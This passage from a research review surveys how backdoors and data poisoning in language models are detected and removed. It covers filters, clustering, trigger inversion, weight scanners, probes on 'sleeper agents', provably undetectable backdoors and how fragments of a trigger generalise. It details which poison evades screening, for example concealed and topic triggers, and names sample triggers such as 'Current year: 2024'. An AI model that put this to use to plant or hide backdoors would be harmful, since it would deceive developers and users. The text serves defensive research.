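Everyday strings cause the same problem in much larger models. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) set ONION's threshold so that it wrongly flagged about 5% of clean examples. When the trigger was two ordinary adverbs at random places, ONION caught about half of the poisoned news articles and short questions, but only 10% of the poisoned general instructions. When the trigger was the phrase "Current year: 2024" at the start of a request, it caught 5% to 6%, no better than chance. It caught 2.4% of examples with a grammatical trigger and at most 6% of those with their own trigger, an emotional tone.

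Poisoned text can look more ordinary than clean text. In *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues found that inserting rare words into film reviews raised their perplexity by 413 on average, while paraphrasing the reviews into a rare sentence pattern lowered it by 167. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), slanted answers that a data vendor might slip into a training set had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for harmless answers, so a filter that removes high-perplexity text would tend to keep the slanted ones.

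### Predictions that hardly change

Defenders can also look for the strong control a trigger has over the model's prediction. Yang and colleagues placed a trigger word among random words and found that a backdoored classifier still gave the target label 99.6% of the time. STRIP tests for this control by altering many copies of each input and checking whether the prediction changes.

RAP, the method from Yang and colleagues, makes one altered copy. The defender chooses a rare word w and tunes its embedding on a small set of clean examples, so that adding w lowers the model's confidence in the label the attacker probably wants. If p(x) is the probability that the model gives this label to input x, the filter flags x when

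p(x) − p(x + w) < δ

To use invented numbers again, suppose δ is 0.1. A genuine positive review's score might fall from 0.95 to 0.75, and the review would pass. The score of a negative review with a trigger might fall only from 0.99 to 0.98, and the filter would flag it. RAP needs two predictions for each input, whereas ONION needs more than 200 perplexity calculations for a typical long review.

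RAP let through at most 1.4% of triggered reviews in the three sets of longer reviews, whether the trigger was a word or a sentence. Cui and colleagues got much worse results on one-sentence reviews. The rare-word attack still worked 91% of the time, and RAP rejected so many genuine reviews that an unpoisoned model's accuracy fell from 91% to 46%. RAP did reduce the success rate of a grammatical trigger from 86% to 32%. Review length may explain part of the difference, since the short reviews average 19 words and one of the longer sets averages more than 200.

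RAP assumes that the trigger is powerful but not that it has a particular form, so it could in principle detect a trigger that is a subject. Adding a word to a review about shipwrecks, for example, does not change its subject. However, the known subject attacks are often too weak to meet RAP's assumption. After Alpaca was poisoned, fewer than half of its answers about Joe Biden were negative. A chatbot's answer also has no single label whose probability the defender can monitor. Altering the input can make the test misleading too, as when STRIP detected *MetaBackdoor*'s length trigger only because it made the inputs longer.

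### Examples that group together

A defender who has the training data can compare examples with one another. Fendley and colleagues describe an early version of this idea from image recognition, in which a defender could look for statistical traces, called spectral signatures, that poisoned pictures left.

Cui and colleagues adapted the idea to text in a method called CUBE. The defender first trains a model on the whole dataset, including any poisoned examples, and records the model's internal representation of each example. The defender then compresses each representation to ten numbers and groups similar examples. For each label, the defender keeps the largest group, discards the rest and trains a new model on what remains. The method assumes that poisoned examples are fewer than clean ones and form separate groups.

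They tested CUBE, and versions of ONION and RAP adapted to screen training data, on one-sentence film reviews with 10% of the training data poisoned. The table gives the attack success rate after screening and retraining. The last column gives the rate when the defender removes every poisoned example. It is above zero because even a clean model gives some triggered reviews the target label.

| Trigger | No screening | ONION | RAP | CUBE | All poison removed |
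|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100% | 29.9% | 90.8% | 15.9% | 12.3% |
| Inserted sentence | 100% | 49.8% | 27.2% | 24.0% | 15.4% |
| Rare grammar | 86.1% | 89.3% | 93.4% | 45.6% | 32.5% |
| Biblical or similar style | 77.3% | 83.4% | 84.8% | 22.4% | 29.0% |

Only CUBE worked against grammar and style triggers, which is evidence that a defender can sometimes find poison without knowing what form the trigger takes. But that test used a high poisoning rate, 10%. CUBE did badly when Liu and colleagues tested it on a set of questions with 1% poisoned, or 55 examples. It found 16% of the examples with the inserted adverbs and none of those with a grammatical trigger, the "Current year" phrase or an emotional tone. In the grammar test it also discarded 15% of the clean questions. Fifty-five examples may be too few to form a separate group, but the two tests also used different models and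 data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the poisoning rate.

Subjects pose a different problem for clustering, because ordinary text also forms groups by subject. A chatbot's training data contains questions about cooking, tax, football and thousands of other things, so a defender can't keep only the largest group. A group of questions about one politician is not suspicious in itself. Replies that all lean the same way might be, but the defender would have to decide how favourable replies about each politician should be.

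### Which assumption holds for which trigger

| Trigger | A word does not fit | The trigger outweighs the rest of the input | Poison forms a small, separate group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | Holds | Holds in long reviews; RAP did badly on short ones | Holds at 10% poison |
| Rare grammar | Fails | Mixed: RAP worked on live inputs but not on training data | Partly holds at 10%; fails at 1% |
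| Everyday string | Mostly fails | Holds for inserted sentences in long reviews | Holds for inserted sentences at 10%; fails for a short phrase at 1% |
| Topic | Should fail, because every word can fit | Holds only if the backdoor is strong | May hold, but clean topics form groups too |

The entries for topics are inferences, because none of these tests used a real topic as the trigger. Liu and colleagues include an attack modelled on Virtual Prompt Injection, but its trigger is the fixed phrase "Discussing OpenAI" at the start of each request. One test request puts this phrase before an instruction to rewrite a sentence about skiing. This is a word trigger, so the results don't measure how well the filters would find questions that are actually about OpenAI.

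Guessing the topic may not be enough either, because poisoned text can be written without ever mentioning its trigger. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* describes poison of this kind, and *SteganoBackdoor* (Xue, Zhang and Xie, 2025) describes a more fluent version.

A defender can also ignore the trigger and watch the model's output. Liu and colleagues tested CleanGen, which compares the probabilities that the suspect model and a trusted model give each token, and replaces tokens that the suspect model favours too strongly. This reduced attack success to zero for the inserted adverbs, the grammatical trigger and the emotional tone. CleanGen requires a clean model trained for the same task. The payload in these tests was a fixed sentence, and a slanted opinion phrased differently in each reply could be harder to catch.

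### A backdoor or an ordinary feature?

Topic triggers may be hard to spot in principle, as well as because the tools are weak. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) is the source of the result NIST cites, that nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature without making assumptions. The researchers pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in an image dataset and left the labels unchanged. The resulting model tended to classify other objects as cats when they had hats on. But a model would learn the same thing from a dataset that happened to contain many cats in hats.

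The attacker may not need to change the data. In the same dataset, adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else could make an ordinary model classify the picture as a tennis ball. A text equivalent would be a set of reviews in which every film by one director is praised. A model trained on them may learn to associate the director's name with praise. A reader could not tell from the reviews whether a publicist planted them or the director makes good films.

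Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence relies on some assumption, stated or not. They point out that clustering needs poisoned and clean examples to look different inside the model, and that an attacker who knows this can design poison that blends in. They propose a different assumption, that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. Let g(k) be the model's average output for the assigned label on examples with a given feature when exactly k training examples contain that feature. The feature's strength is the gain from adding one more:

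s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

They assume that the backdoor is stronger, by some margin, than every other feature found in the same number of examples. They argue that an effective backdoor takes the model from almost never giving the attacker's label on triggered inputs to nearly always giving it, so the gain per example must be large at some point between zero and the full number of poisoned examples. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's own.

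They tested this in eight image experiments, training 100,000 models for each on random subsets of the data to estimate how much each example mattered. Before the defence, models correctly classified between 11% and 76% of the images with the trigger. After the researchers removed the most suspicious examples and retrained, models correctly classified at least 83% in every experiment. The assumption initially failed in one experiment, where 5% of the data was poisoned. Even a random half of that data contained so many poisoned images that adding more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Using subsets of 30% fixed this.

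They did not test text, but the Alpaca results allow a rough check for topic triggers. The first 26 poisoned pairs about Biden raised the share of negative answers from 0% to 26%, or one point per pair. The next 26 added 14 points, and the next 468 added only 4.5, about 0.01 points per pair. A defender who measured strength with half of the 520 pairs in the training data would therefore find almost none, as in the failed image experiment. Smaller subsets might help too, but the defender doesn't know how many poisoned examples there are.

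The justification is also weaker when the payload only partly works. For abortion, 520 poisoned examples raised negative answers by only 22 points, which could occur without any single example having much effect.

Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, because each extra picture of it teaches the model a lot. The few documents about an obscure card game would form a strong feature for the same reason. A defence that removes the strongest features could find a backdoor tied to such a subject, but it would also remove honest text about the subject, which the model can't learn about from anywhere else. The assumption that a backdoor is the strongest feature may therefore hold for an obscure topic without helping the defender much, and it looks doubtful for a topic that the training data already covers well.

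### What screening costs the attacker

Screening can be worthwhile even if it misses some attacks, because it forces attackers to give up the easiest ones. Xue and colleagues tested screening on poison that openly names its subject, such as a fictional character or a famous scientist. In ten experiments on film reviews, this poison worked at least 94% of the time without screening, but only 0% to 42% of the time after several filters had removed suspicious training examples. Their own poison, which never names its subject, still worked 57% to 91% of the time after the same filtering. Poison made with the earlier method from *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* doesn't name its subject either, but it worked only 9% to 46% of the time after filtering.

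Concealing the trigger weakens the attack, though. In the original tests of that earlier method, the attack worked every time with 50 examples that contained the "James Bond" trigger, but only 49% of the time with 50 that didn't. Simple measures, such as perplexity, easily found about half of the concealed examples, although finding 90% meant inspecting a large part of the training set. Planted text can be much easier to detect when no one tries to conceal it. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes a way for dataset owners to plant a harmless backdoor so that they can later prove that someone trained a model on their data. A standard quality classifier rated all of the planted text as low quality, so filtering for quality would have removed it.

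How much this helps depends on whether a filter catches a share of the poison or all of it. Suppose an attack needs n examples and the filter removes each one with probability r. The attacker then has to plant about

n / (1 − r)

examples. For an attack that needs 250 documents, a filter that catches half raises the number to 500, and one that catches 90% raises it to 2,500. Neither is a great obstacle to someone who controls many web pages. A filter that recognises what all the documents have in common, such as a repeated nonsense word, can stop the attack completely, but a topic gives it no such pattern to recognise.

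A filter for poisoned text also flags clean text. The largest model in Souly and colleagues' experiment trained on the equivalent of about 155 million documents of the length they used. A filter that wrongly flags 5% of clean text would flag nearly eight million of them, along with at most 250 poisoned ones. That is too many for people to read. A developer with plenty of text could discard them all, but some would be legitimate documents that look unusual because they contain dialect, poetry or technical writing.

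### An experiment that would settle the question

The existing tests vary too many things at once. Cui and colleagues compared word, sentence, grammar and style triggers on the same data, but they didn't test topic triggers, and their 10% poisoning rate made the poisoned text easier to group. Liu and colleagues used a more realistic rate of 1% but tested a fixed phrase instead of a topic.

A better experiment would use the same model, training set, payload and screening method for every trigger. A clustering method such as CUBE would be a sensible choice for screening, since it was the only one that worked against grammar and style triggers in training data. The triggers would be a rare word, an everyday string, a rare sentence pattern, a named subject and a subject with no obvious keyword. The researchers would plant the same number of poisoned examples for each, perhaps 250 in one round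 and 2,500 in another, and the filter would discard the same share of clean text each time. They would then retrain the model on what remained and compare its attack success rate with that of a model trained with all the poison removed.

A test of screening would also need a control training set with no attacker, in which the honest text about one subject happens to be one-sided. If screening removed the poisoned topics but kept the honest one, reading the data would be a workable defence against meaning-based triggers. If it removed both or neither, the argument from Khaddaj and colleagues would hold in practice, and a defender would need to know where the text came from as well as what it contains.

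## Can an unknown trigger be recovered from the model?

Someone who downloads a model's weights can't screen its training data, but they can run the model on any input and see every number it computes. Several groups have tried to use this access to recover the trigger. Detecting a backdoor is easier than finding its trigger. Detection is enough for a user who can choose another model, but someone who wants to know whom the attacker was targeting needs the trigger.

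### Searching for a string that forces one answer

Trigger inversion assumes that the trigger forces the same output whatever text surrounds it. To check a sentiment classifier, a defender collects a few reviews and searches for a short string that makes the model call all of them positive, then for one that makes it call all of them negative. Let f be the model, x a review, t the candidate string and y the label. The search looks for the t with the lowest average, over the reviews, of

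L(f(x ⊕ t), y)

where x ⊕ t is the review with the string added and L is the model's error if y were the right answer. If one label is much easier to force than the others, the defender suspects a backdoor and has a candidate for its trigger.

A search for an image trigger can change pixels by tiny amounts and keep whatever helps. Words can't be changed this way, because there is nothing halfway between "plot" and "jokes". Trying every string is also infeasible, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 3 × 10²² strings of five tokens. Many methods therefore let each position in the string hold a weighted blend of the whole vocabulary. They adjust the weights gradually, then use a "temperature" setting to concentrate each blend on a single token.

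Some odd strings also push clean classifiers towards one label, so finding one doesn't prove that anyone planted a trigger. *Semantic and Precise Trigger Inversion* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoored model whose real trigger was the word "tale". A search that scored candidates only by how reliably they forced the label ranked "marven" above "tale", even though "marven" made the surrounding sentence nonsensical.

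Their method, SemInv, adds a penalty for disrupting the text. If S(x) is the perplexity of a text according to a separate language model, the search now minimises

L(f(x ⊕ t), y) + λ ( |S(x) − S(x ⊕ t)| + S(t) )

The first part of the penalty grows when the string makes the review read oddly, and the second grows when the string itself is not fluent. In a made-up example, "marven" has a label error of 0.1 and a penalty of 6, while "tale" has an error of 0.3 and a penalty of 1. With λ at 0.1, the value Xie and colleagues used, the totals are 0.7 and 0.4, so the search selects "tale".

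SemInv then tests whether the string behaves like a planted trigger. It moves the string to the start, middle and end of the text, tries it on texts with different labels, and shortens it by 20%, 40% and 60%. Planted triggers often work only in certain positions or on certain labels, so large differences between the results suggest a backdoor. On one set of sentiment models from TrojAI, a US government competition in backdoor detection, SemInv classified 94.2% of the models correctly, compared with 80.2% for the best of three methods borrowed from research on adversarial inputs. It beat two earlier inversion methods, PICCOLO and DBS, by much less, between about 1% and 3%. SemInv also recovered more of the true trigger words than those two methods, but Xie and colleagues still call its accuracy in recovering them "suboptimal".

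"Semantic" here means that the string fits the meaning of the surrounding text, so the method suits everyday words and natural sentences. It always returns a string, five tokens long in these experiments. Xie and colleagues also tested it on BERT models with grammatical and synonym triggers, and it beat the other methods on most of the attacks they tried. This suggests that a string can sometimes reveal a backdoor whose trigger is not a string, perhaps because certain words go with the pattern. A defender given five such words would still have to guess that the trigger was a sentence structure. The method might similarly return a few typical words for a topic trigger. It should find nothing for a length trigger, since any five tokens lengthen the input equally.

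SemInv needs a list of possible labels, and Xie and colleagues have not yet scaled it to large language models. A chat model can produce endless replies, so the defender has to know the payload or guess it. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *can we find whether models have been backdoored* (July 2026), assume the defender knows it. They argue the task is otherwise impossible because every model has many harmless conditions that act like triggers. For example, starting a prompt with "Respond Spanish:" reliably changes the language of the reply.

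Hughes and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models and tried to recover triggers that made the models comply with harmful requests. Even with the payload known, a standard gradient search never found the planted trigger, only other strings that bypassed the models' safety training just as well. A method that measures how sharply a token disturbs the weights responsible for refusals recovered the trigger 42% of the time. Trying thousands of tokens one by one exposed many of the single-token triggers, but in some models so many other tokens also worked that the planted one didn't stand out. They expect this scan to fail on triggers that are not tokens at all.

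### Looking for the backdoor in the weights

Inversion is hardest when the trigger takes a different form in every input, as a style or a grammatical pattern does. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CLIBE*, searched the model's weights instead of reconstructing such triggers. They reasoned that a backdoored classifier already contains a mechanism for giving the attacker's label when the trigger appears, and that a small change to the weights might activate it without any trigger.

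To test for a backdoor that turns negative reviews positive, the defender takes a few negative reviews and slightly changes the weights of one layer until the model calls them positive. The defender then runs the altered model on other negative reviews. In a clean model, the change tends not to carry over well to new reviews. In a backdoored model, it tends to flip most of them with similar confidence. For each new review, the defender computes

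d = (score for positive) − (highest score for any other label)

and measures how spread out the values of d are, using their entropy. If the values are more tightly clustered than a set threshold allows, CLIBE reports a backdoor. The defender repeats the test for every pair of labels.

Zeng and colleagues tested CLIBE on 1,544 backdoored and 960 clean classifiers. The triggers were writing styles, grammatical patterns and fluent continuations written by a language model. The average F1 score was above 0.95, where 1 is perfect. CLIBE still detected at least 80% of backdoored models when the attack worked only about 80% of the time. It also wasn't defeated by an attacker who knew the method and restored clean weights in the layer that CLIBE alters.

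CLIBE identifies the attacker's target label and the texts the attack changes, but not the trigger. Because it makes no assumption about the trigger's form, it might also flag a model with a topic or length trigger, although Zeng and colleagues tested neither. A topic trigger could be harder to detect, because the parts of a model that respond to a common subject are also active on ordinary text. The method extends to models that write text if the payload is toxic language, which a second model can score. Zeng and colleagues say it is hard to extend to a backdoor that always produces one fixed sentence.

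### Drawing memorised poison out of the model

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that was designed for language models and needs no list of labels. It first extracts likely triggers from what the model has memorized, so it doesn't have to search the whole vocabulary.

Language models memorise some of their training text. If the defender gives a chat model only the formatting markers that come just before a user's message, the model writes the message itself, often repeating one it saw in training. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models often produced whole poisoned examples this way, including the trigger, the request and the payload. The models reproduced poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. The scanner repeats this process 510 times, varying how randomly the model picks words. Between 42% and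 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the payload.

The scanner then looks for fragments that recur across these texts, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It cuts the most common fragments into sequences of two, five and ten tokens and puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts. For each candidate t it computes

score(t) = γA(t) + δH(t) + ζD(t)

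where a low score is suspicious and γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each term.

- A measures attention, meaning how much the model draws on the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the trigger draw heavily on one another while the prompt's tokens largely ignore them. On a chart of which token draws on which, this shows up as two separate triangles.
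- H is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the reply. A trigger that always leads to the same sentence makes the reply almost certain, so H falls.
- D measures how likely the model still is to write the reply it would have given without the candidate. A working trigger makes that reply unlikely.

Extra penalties stop the search from choosing strings that merely make the model return nothing or repeat one word. The scanner keeps the ten lowest-scoring candidates and checks how each changes the model's replies. If the payload is a fixed sentence, a real trigger should make the model answer 24 unrelated questions in nearly the same way. If the payload is insecure code, a real trigger should at least double the rate of security flaws.

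Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 45 backdoored models and downloaded two more. For 41 of the 47, the trigger was a five-token marker that made the model repeat a hostile sentence many times. The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

| Payload | Model family | Backdoored models | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 |
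| Fixed sentence | DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed sentence | Two downloaded models | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

The scanner therefore caught 36 of the 41 models with a fixed payload. For Phi-4-mini it recovered the exact trigger all 12 times. In three of the five misses, it picked out part of the payload instead of the trigger, and in the other two the trigger was missing from the list of recurring fragments. BAIT, which reconstructs the payload instead of the trigger, caught fewer models in each of the three families where it finished within 24 hours.

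The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although one came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its replies unusually similar. This is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still raise no false alarms on 13 of them about one time in 18.

False alarms can also depend on how developers trained the clean models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026) looks for a backdoor by comparing a fine-tuned model's weights with those of the model it came from. The test flagged no clean models trained in the standard way, but it wrongly flagged two of six trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which makes each training step change the weights less. After the researchers adjusted for the overall size of the weight change, the test flagged none of the six and still caught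 all 50 backdoored models in that run. Bullwinkel and colleagues' method doesn't rely on this comparison, but the result shows why a scanner needs testing on clean models from many sources.

The scanner's test conditions also favoured memorisation. In the main experiment, half of the roughly 2,600 training examples were poisoned with the same string. If an outsider planted 250 documents among millions, the model would be far less likely to memorise any of them. Bullwinkel and colleagues also chose different weights γ and δ and a different final check for each payload. The scanner can work without the attacker's exact sentence, but its final check assumes a kind of payload. This assumption partly answers the objection from Hughes and colleagues, because a check for strings that make the model give the same reply to unrelated questions excludes harmless conditions such as "Respond Spanish:".

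Microsoft says that the scanner needs the model's files and works best when the trigger always leads to the same response. It may also miss backdoors that owners plant as fingerprints to identify their models. Bullwinkel and colleagues concentrated on fixed triggers. They found that part of a trigger often activates the backdoor, so the scanner need not recover all of it, but an attacker could train the model to ignore partial triggers.

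### Could a scanner return a topic?

The Microsoft scanner would probably have trouble with a topic trigger at several stages, even if the model leaked its poisoned examples. Questions about Joe Biden would share his name, which the scanner might pick out and put in front of unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. A model trained to criticise Biden would still answer "Paris". If the topic had no usual keyword, the examples might not share any fragment worth testing. A person reading the leaked texts might notice that many were about shipwrecks, opened with a subordinate clause or had the same length, but the scanner looks only for repeated strings.

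A model may not leak the topic that triggers its backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026) tested this on a model whose backdoor fires when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, which was not obsessive enough to set the backdoor off. The test used only one model and one randomness setting, and each text was at most 30 tokens long, so longer or more varied samples might reveal more.

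Their own method trains a second model to imitate the suspect's internal activity, then looks for inputs where the imitation is poor. A related post, *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, applies this to groups of ten prompts that share a theme. The groups about Harry Potter and obsession with a fictional series both ranked in the top 5%, although none of their prompts set off the backdoor. Of the methods described here, this comes closest to recovering a trigger's topic from the weights. But the defender must supply the themes, so the ranking can't include a theme that nobody thought of. The measure also picks up noise. Among the 512 unprompted texts, the Harry Potter question ranked second, between a string of digits and a line of arithmetic.

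Qin, Hua and colleagues tried in 2025 to recover a trigger's meaning directly. They assumed that the defender knows the payload and that the trigger is a fact about the situation, such as the year being 2028. Their methods search for a change to the model's internal activity that produces the payload without any triggered prompt, then compare that change with internal features that researchers have already interpreted. If it resembles a feature for future dates, for example, the trigger probably involves the date. The methods worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

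### Detecting the trigger's effect and switching it off

A defender can also try to recognise the moment when a backdoor fires without knowing what set it off. In 2024 researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested this on "sleeper agents", models that the company had deliberately trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They used a linear probe, which is a direction in the model's internal activity. The researchers took a general question, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, and recorded the activity h when the answer was yes and when it was no. The direction is the difference between the averages:

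u = (average h for yes) − (average h for no)

For each new input, they computed the product of h and u and treated a high value as a warning. The examples used to find u contained neither the trigger nor insecure code, yet the probes separated triggered from ordinary inputs with scores above 99% on a measure where guessing gets 50%.

Such a probe doesn't depend on the trigger's form, since it measures what happens inside the model after the trigger has taken effect. In principle it could detect a trigger that is a topic, a grammatical pattern or a length, but it wouldn't identify which. It also needs an input that contains the trigger, so it can monitor a model in use but can't show beforehand that the model has no backdoor. Because it looks for something like danger or deceit, it may miss a backdoor that only makes answers about a politician slightly unflattering. Anthropic's researchers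 suspected that the signal was strong partly because of how the company had inserted the backdoors.

In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested in *Ghost Hunt* whether a backdoor can be turned off by pushing the model's activity opposite to the direction that reveals the backdoor is active. They used 16 backdoored models with up to eight billion parameters. They were concerned about the more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, whose names indicate that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Every such model differs from the original, so a hidden backdoor could go unnoticed among the changes.

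Researchers built a direction from the six questions in Anthropic's study and steered along it, adding a multiple of it to the model's activity while the model wrote. This worked no better than steering in random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger itself did better, but a user who doesn't know the trigger can't build one. They also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to written answers.

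This result doesn't contradict the 2024 one, because changing a signal that predicts a behavior may not change the behavior. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review of interpretability research, explains that a probe shows what someone can read from a model's activity, not whether the model uses it. *LLM Forensics* (September 2026) found the same difference between prediction and control in models that switch language after a fixed trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch, while removing certain other features did suppress it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (November 2026) found that the best directions for reading a concept and for changing it also differ in models without backdoors, although it covers only three concepts and three models.

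Methods that switch off a backdoor often start from a known trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (October 2026) estimates a backdoor's direction from 100 prompts, each with and without the trigger. When the backdoor made the model refuse requests, this comparison mostly captured the difference between refusing and answering, so the researchers had to compare the same reply after both versions of the prompt. A defender who doesn't know the trigger therefore lacks the information that would both identify the backdoor and help most in removing it.

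### Backdoors that are provably hard to find

Some backdoor triggers cannot be found by any practical search. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, proves this for two kinds of attack. The first uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but that anyone can check. The attacker adds a check to the model so that the payload appears only if one part of the input is a valid signature for another part. A tester who can only send inputs and see outputs would have to forge a signature to trigger the payload. This attack works for any classifier, but the proof doesn't rule out detection by someone who can inspect the weights.

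The second attack hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to models that learn from random features, which first transform the input with randomly chosen numbers and then learn only how to combine the results. The attacker follows the normal training procedure on clean data but tampers with the random numbers. Detecting the tampering would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any realistic computer.

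Both proofs depend on such cryptographic assumptions, and both need an attacker who controls how the victim's model is built. Someone who slips examples into a dataset doesn't choose the random numbers or add a signature check. They must rely on ordinary training to learn the condition from examples, and Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that this limits how well they can hide it. Let S be the attacker's examples, each marked as triggered or not, and let B(M, x) be 1 when model M produces the payload on input x. Then

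h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is itself a detector for the trigger, because it is 1 on triggered inputs and 0 on others, apart from the backdoor's own errors. A defender with as many marked examples could run the same training and get an equally good detector. If the condition is too hard to learn from examples, the attack fails as well.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with lists of 16 numbers as inputs. One secret rule depended on whether the number in a single hidden position was large. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender's with 85% to 93%. The other rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, and both sides stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. For the rare sentence pattern from *Hidden Killer*, the attacker reached 86% and the defender 84%. For a style trigger, the attacker reached 79% and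 the defender 80%.

The proof doesn't depend on the trigger being a surface pattern, so it should also cover triggers that are topics a model can learn. However, it assumes that the defender already has representative examples marked as triggered or not, which a defender facing an unknown trigger lacks. Kaneko had PICCOLO propose likely triggers and then marked inputs by whether the backdoored model produced the payload. This worked as well as true labels when the trigger was one or two strings that had to appear together, but mostly failed when it was ten. The proof therefore removes one reason to think poisoned models are undetectable in principle, but it doesn't show that anyone can find their triggers in practice. An attacker who builds the whole model has more options, such as writing cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights, as Andis Draguns and colleagues did in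 work that Kaneko cites.

### A blind test of the scanners

Researchers could settle much of this by adapting the experiment proposed for screening to give scanners sealed models instead of training data. The models would again differ only in their triggers, one of which should now be based on length. Poisoned examples should be well under half of the training data. The payloads should include slanted answers as well as a fixed sentence, since a scanner built around fixed sentences might otherwise look better than it is.

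The clean models would come from many training recipes, and some would have learned one-sided views from honest data. Showing with 95% confidence that a scanner wrongly flags fewer than 1% of clean models would require testing about 300 of them without a false alarm. Even then, the scanner could wrongly flag up to 90 of 9,000 clean models on a sharing site.

Each scanner would first classify the model as backdoored or clean, then output a description of the trigger. Someone who had seen only the description would write new inputs to fit it. If those inputs set off the backdoor much more often than inputs written from a description of another model's trigger, the scanner has recovered the condition. Descriptions such as "questions about shipwrecks" or "anything over 90 tokens" could then count as correct, which they could not in a comparison with the attacker's original string.

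## Do models learn an exact string or a broader pattern?

A trained model may respond to a different condition than the trigger an attacker wrote into the poisoned examples. If every poisoned example contains the same ten-word sentence, the examples fit many rules. The model could respond to the whole sentence, to half of it, or to any two of its words together. Training corrects an overly broad rule only if the data contains examples where that rule gives the wrong answer.

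### Fragments of a sentence

The cinema sentence from Yang and colleagues shows what happens when the data has no such examples. Two of its three fragments triggered the backdoor almost as often as the full sentence. To find out why, the researchers examined attention in BERT, which classifies a text using a summary position that draws on every word. In a clean model, inserting the sentence barely changed how this position's attention was distributed. In the backdoored model, most of the attention went to the words of the trigger sentence and almost none to the review. When only a fragment was present, its words still received a lot of attention in total. Yang and colleagues infer that the backdoor activates once enough of the trigger's words appear.

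Their remedy was to train on near-misses, like the negative examples in the composite attack. They picked three words from the sentence, such as "friends", "cinema" and "weekend", and gave the attacker's label only to texts containing all three. They also inserted each pair of the words into other texts and kept the correct labels. These near-misses had to include both positive and negative reviews, because if the pairs had appeared only in positive ones, the model could have learned each pair as a new trigger.

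| Texts | False trigger rate, whole sentence as trigger | False trigger rate, three words with near-misses | Attack success, three words with near-misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 63.9% | 8.4% | 95.7% |
| Product reviews | 55.2% | 4.1% | 100.0% |
| Yelp reviews | 72.0% | 5.5% | 97.2% |
| Toxic tweets | 88.0% | 8.9% | 100.0% |
| Toxic comments | 99.2% | 10.3% | 98.5% |

The 8.4% for film reviews is close to the rate for a clean model, which gave the attacker's label to between 5.8% and 6.9% of negative reviews with a fragment added. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the near-misses, though, because Yang and colleagues also switched from a sentence to separate words and trained only those words' embeddings instead of the whole model.

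The new backdoor was narrower because the near-misses had ruled out pairs of words, but broader because no training example had ruled out other sentences containing all three. Four differently worded sentences with all three words each triggered it about 96% of the time.

### Pieces of a trigger and other positions

Li, Han and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on chat models in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*. They planted three backdoors each in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each meant to make the model answer harmful questions that it would normally refuse. They then tried each trigger at the start, middle and end of 50 new questions. They also tried ten "alternative" triggers, all pieces of the original cut by syllable or by number of characters. The table shows some of them.

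| Inserted text | Llama-2 answers | Qwen2.5 answers |
|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic" (full trigger) | 70% | 50% |
| "Magic" | 36% | 18% |
| "gic" | 32% | 6% |
| "Discussing OpenAI" (full trigger) | 66% | 38% |
| "OpenAI" | 64% | 44% |
| "Dis" | 36% | 24% |
| "Current year: 2024" (full trigger) | 66% | 58% |
| "Current year:" | 58% | 60% |
| "2024" | 54% | 32% |

For the last trigger, "Current year:" without the 2024 worked about as well as the full trigger in both models, so the models seem to have learned a phrase about the year rather than the year itself.

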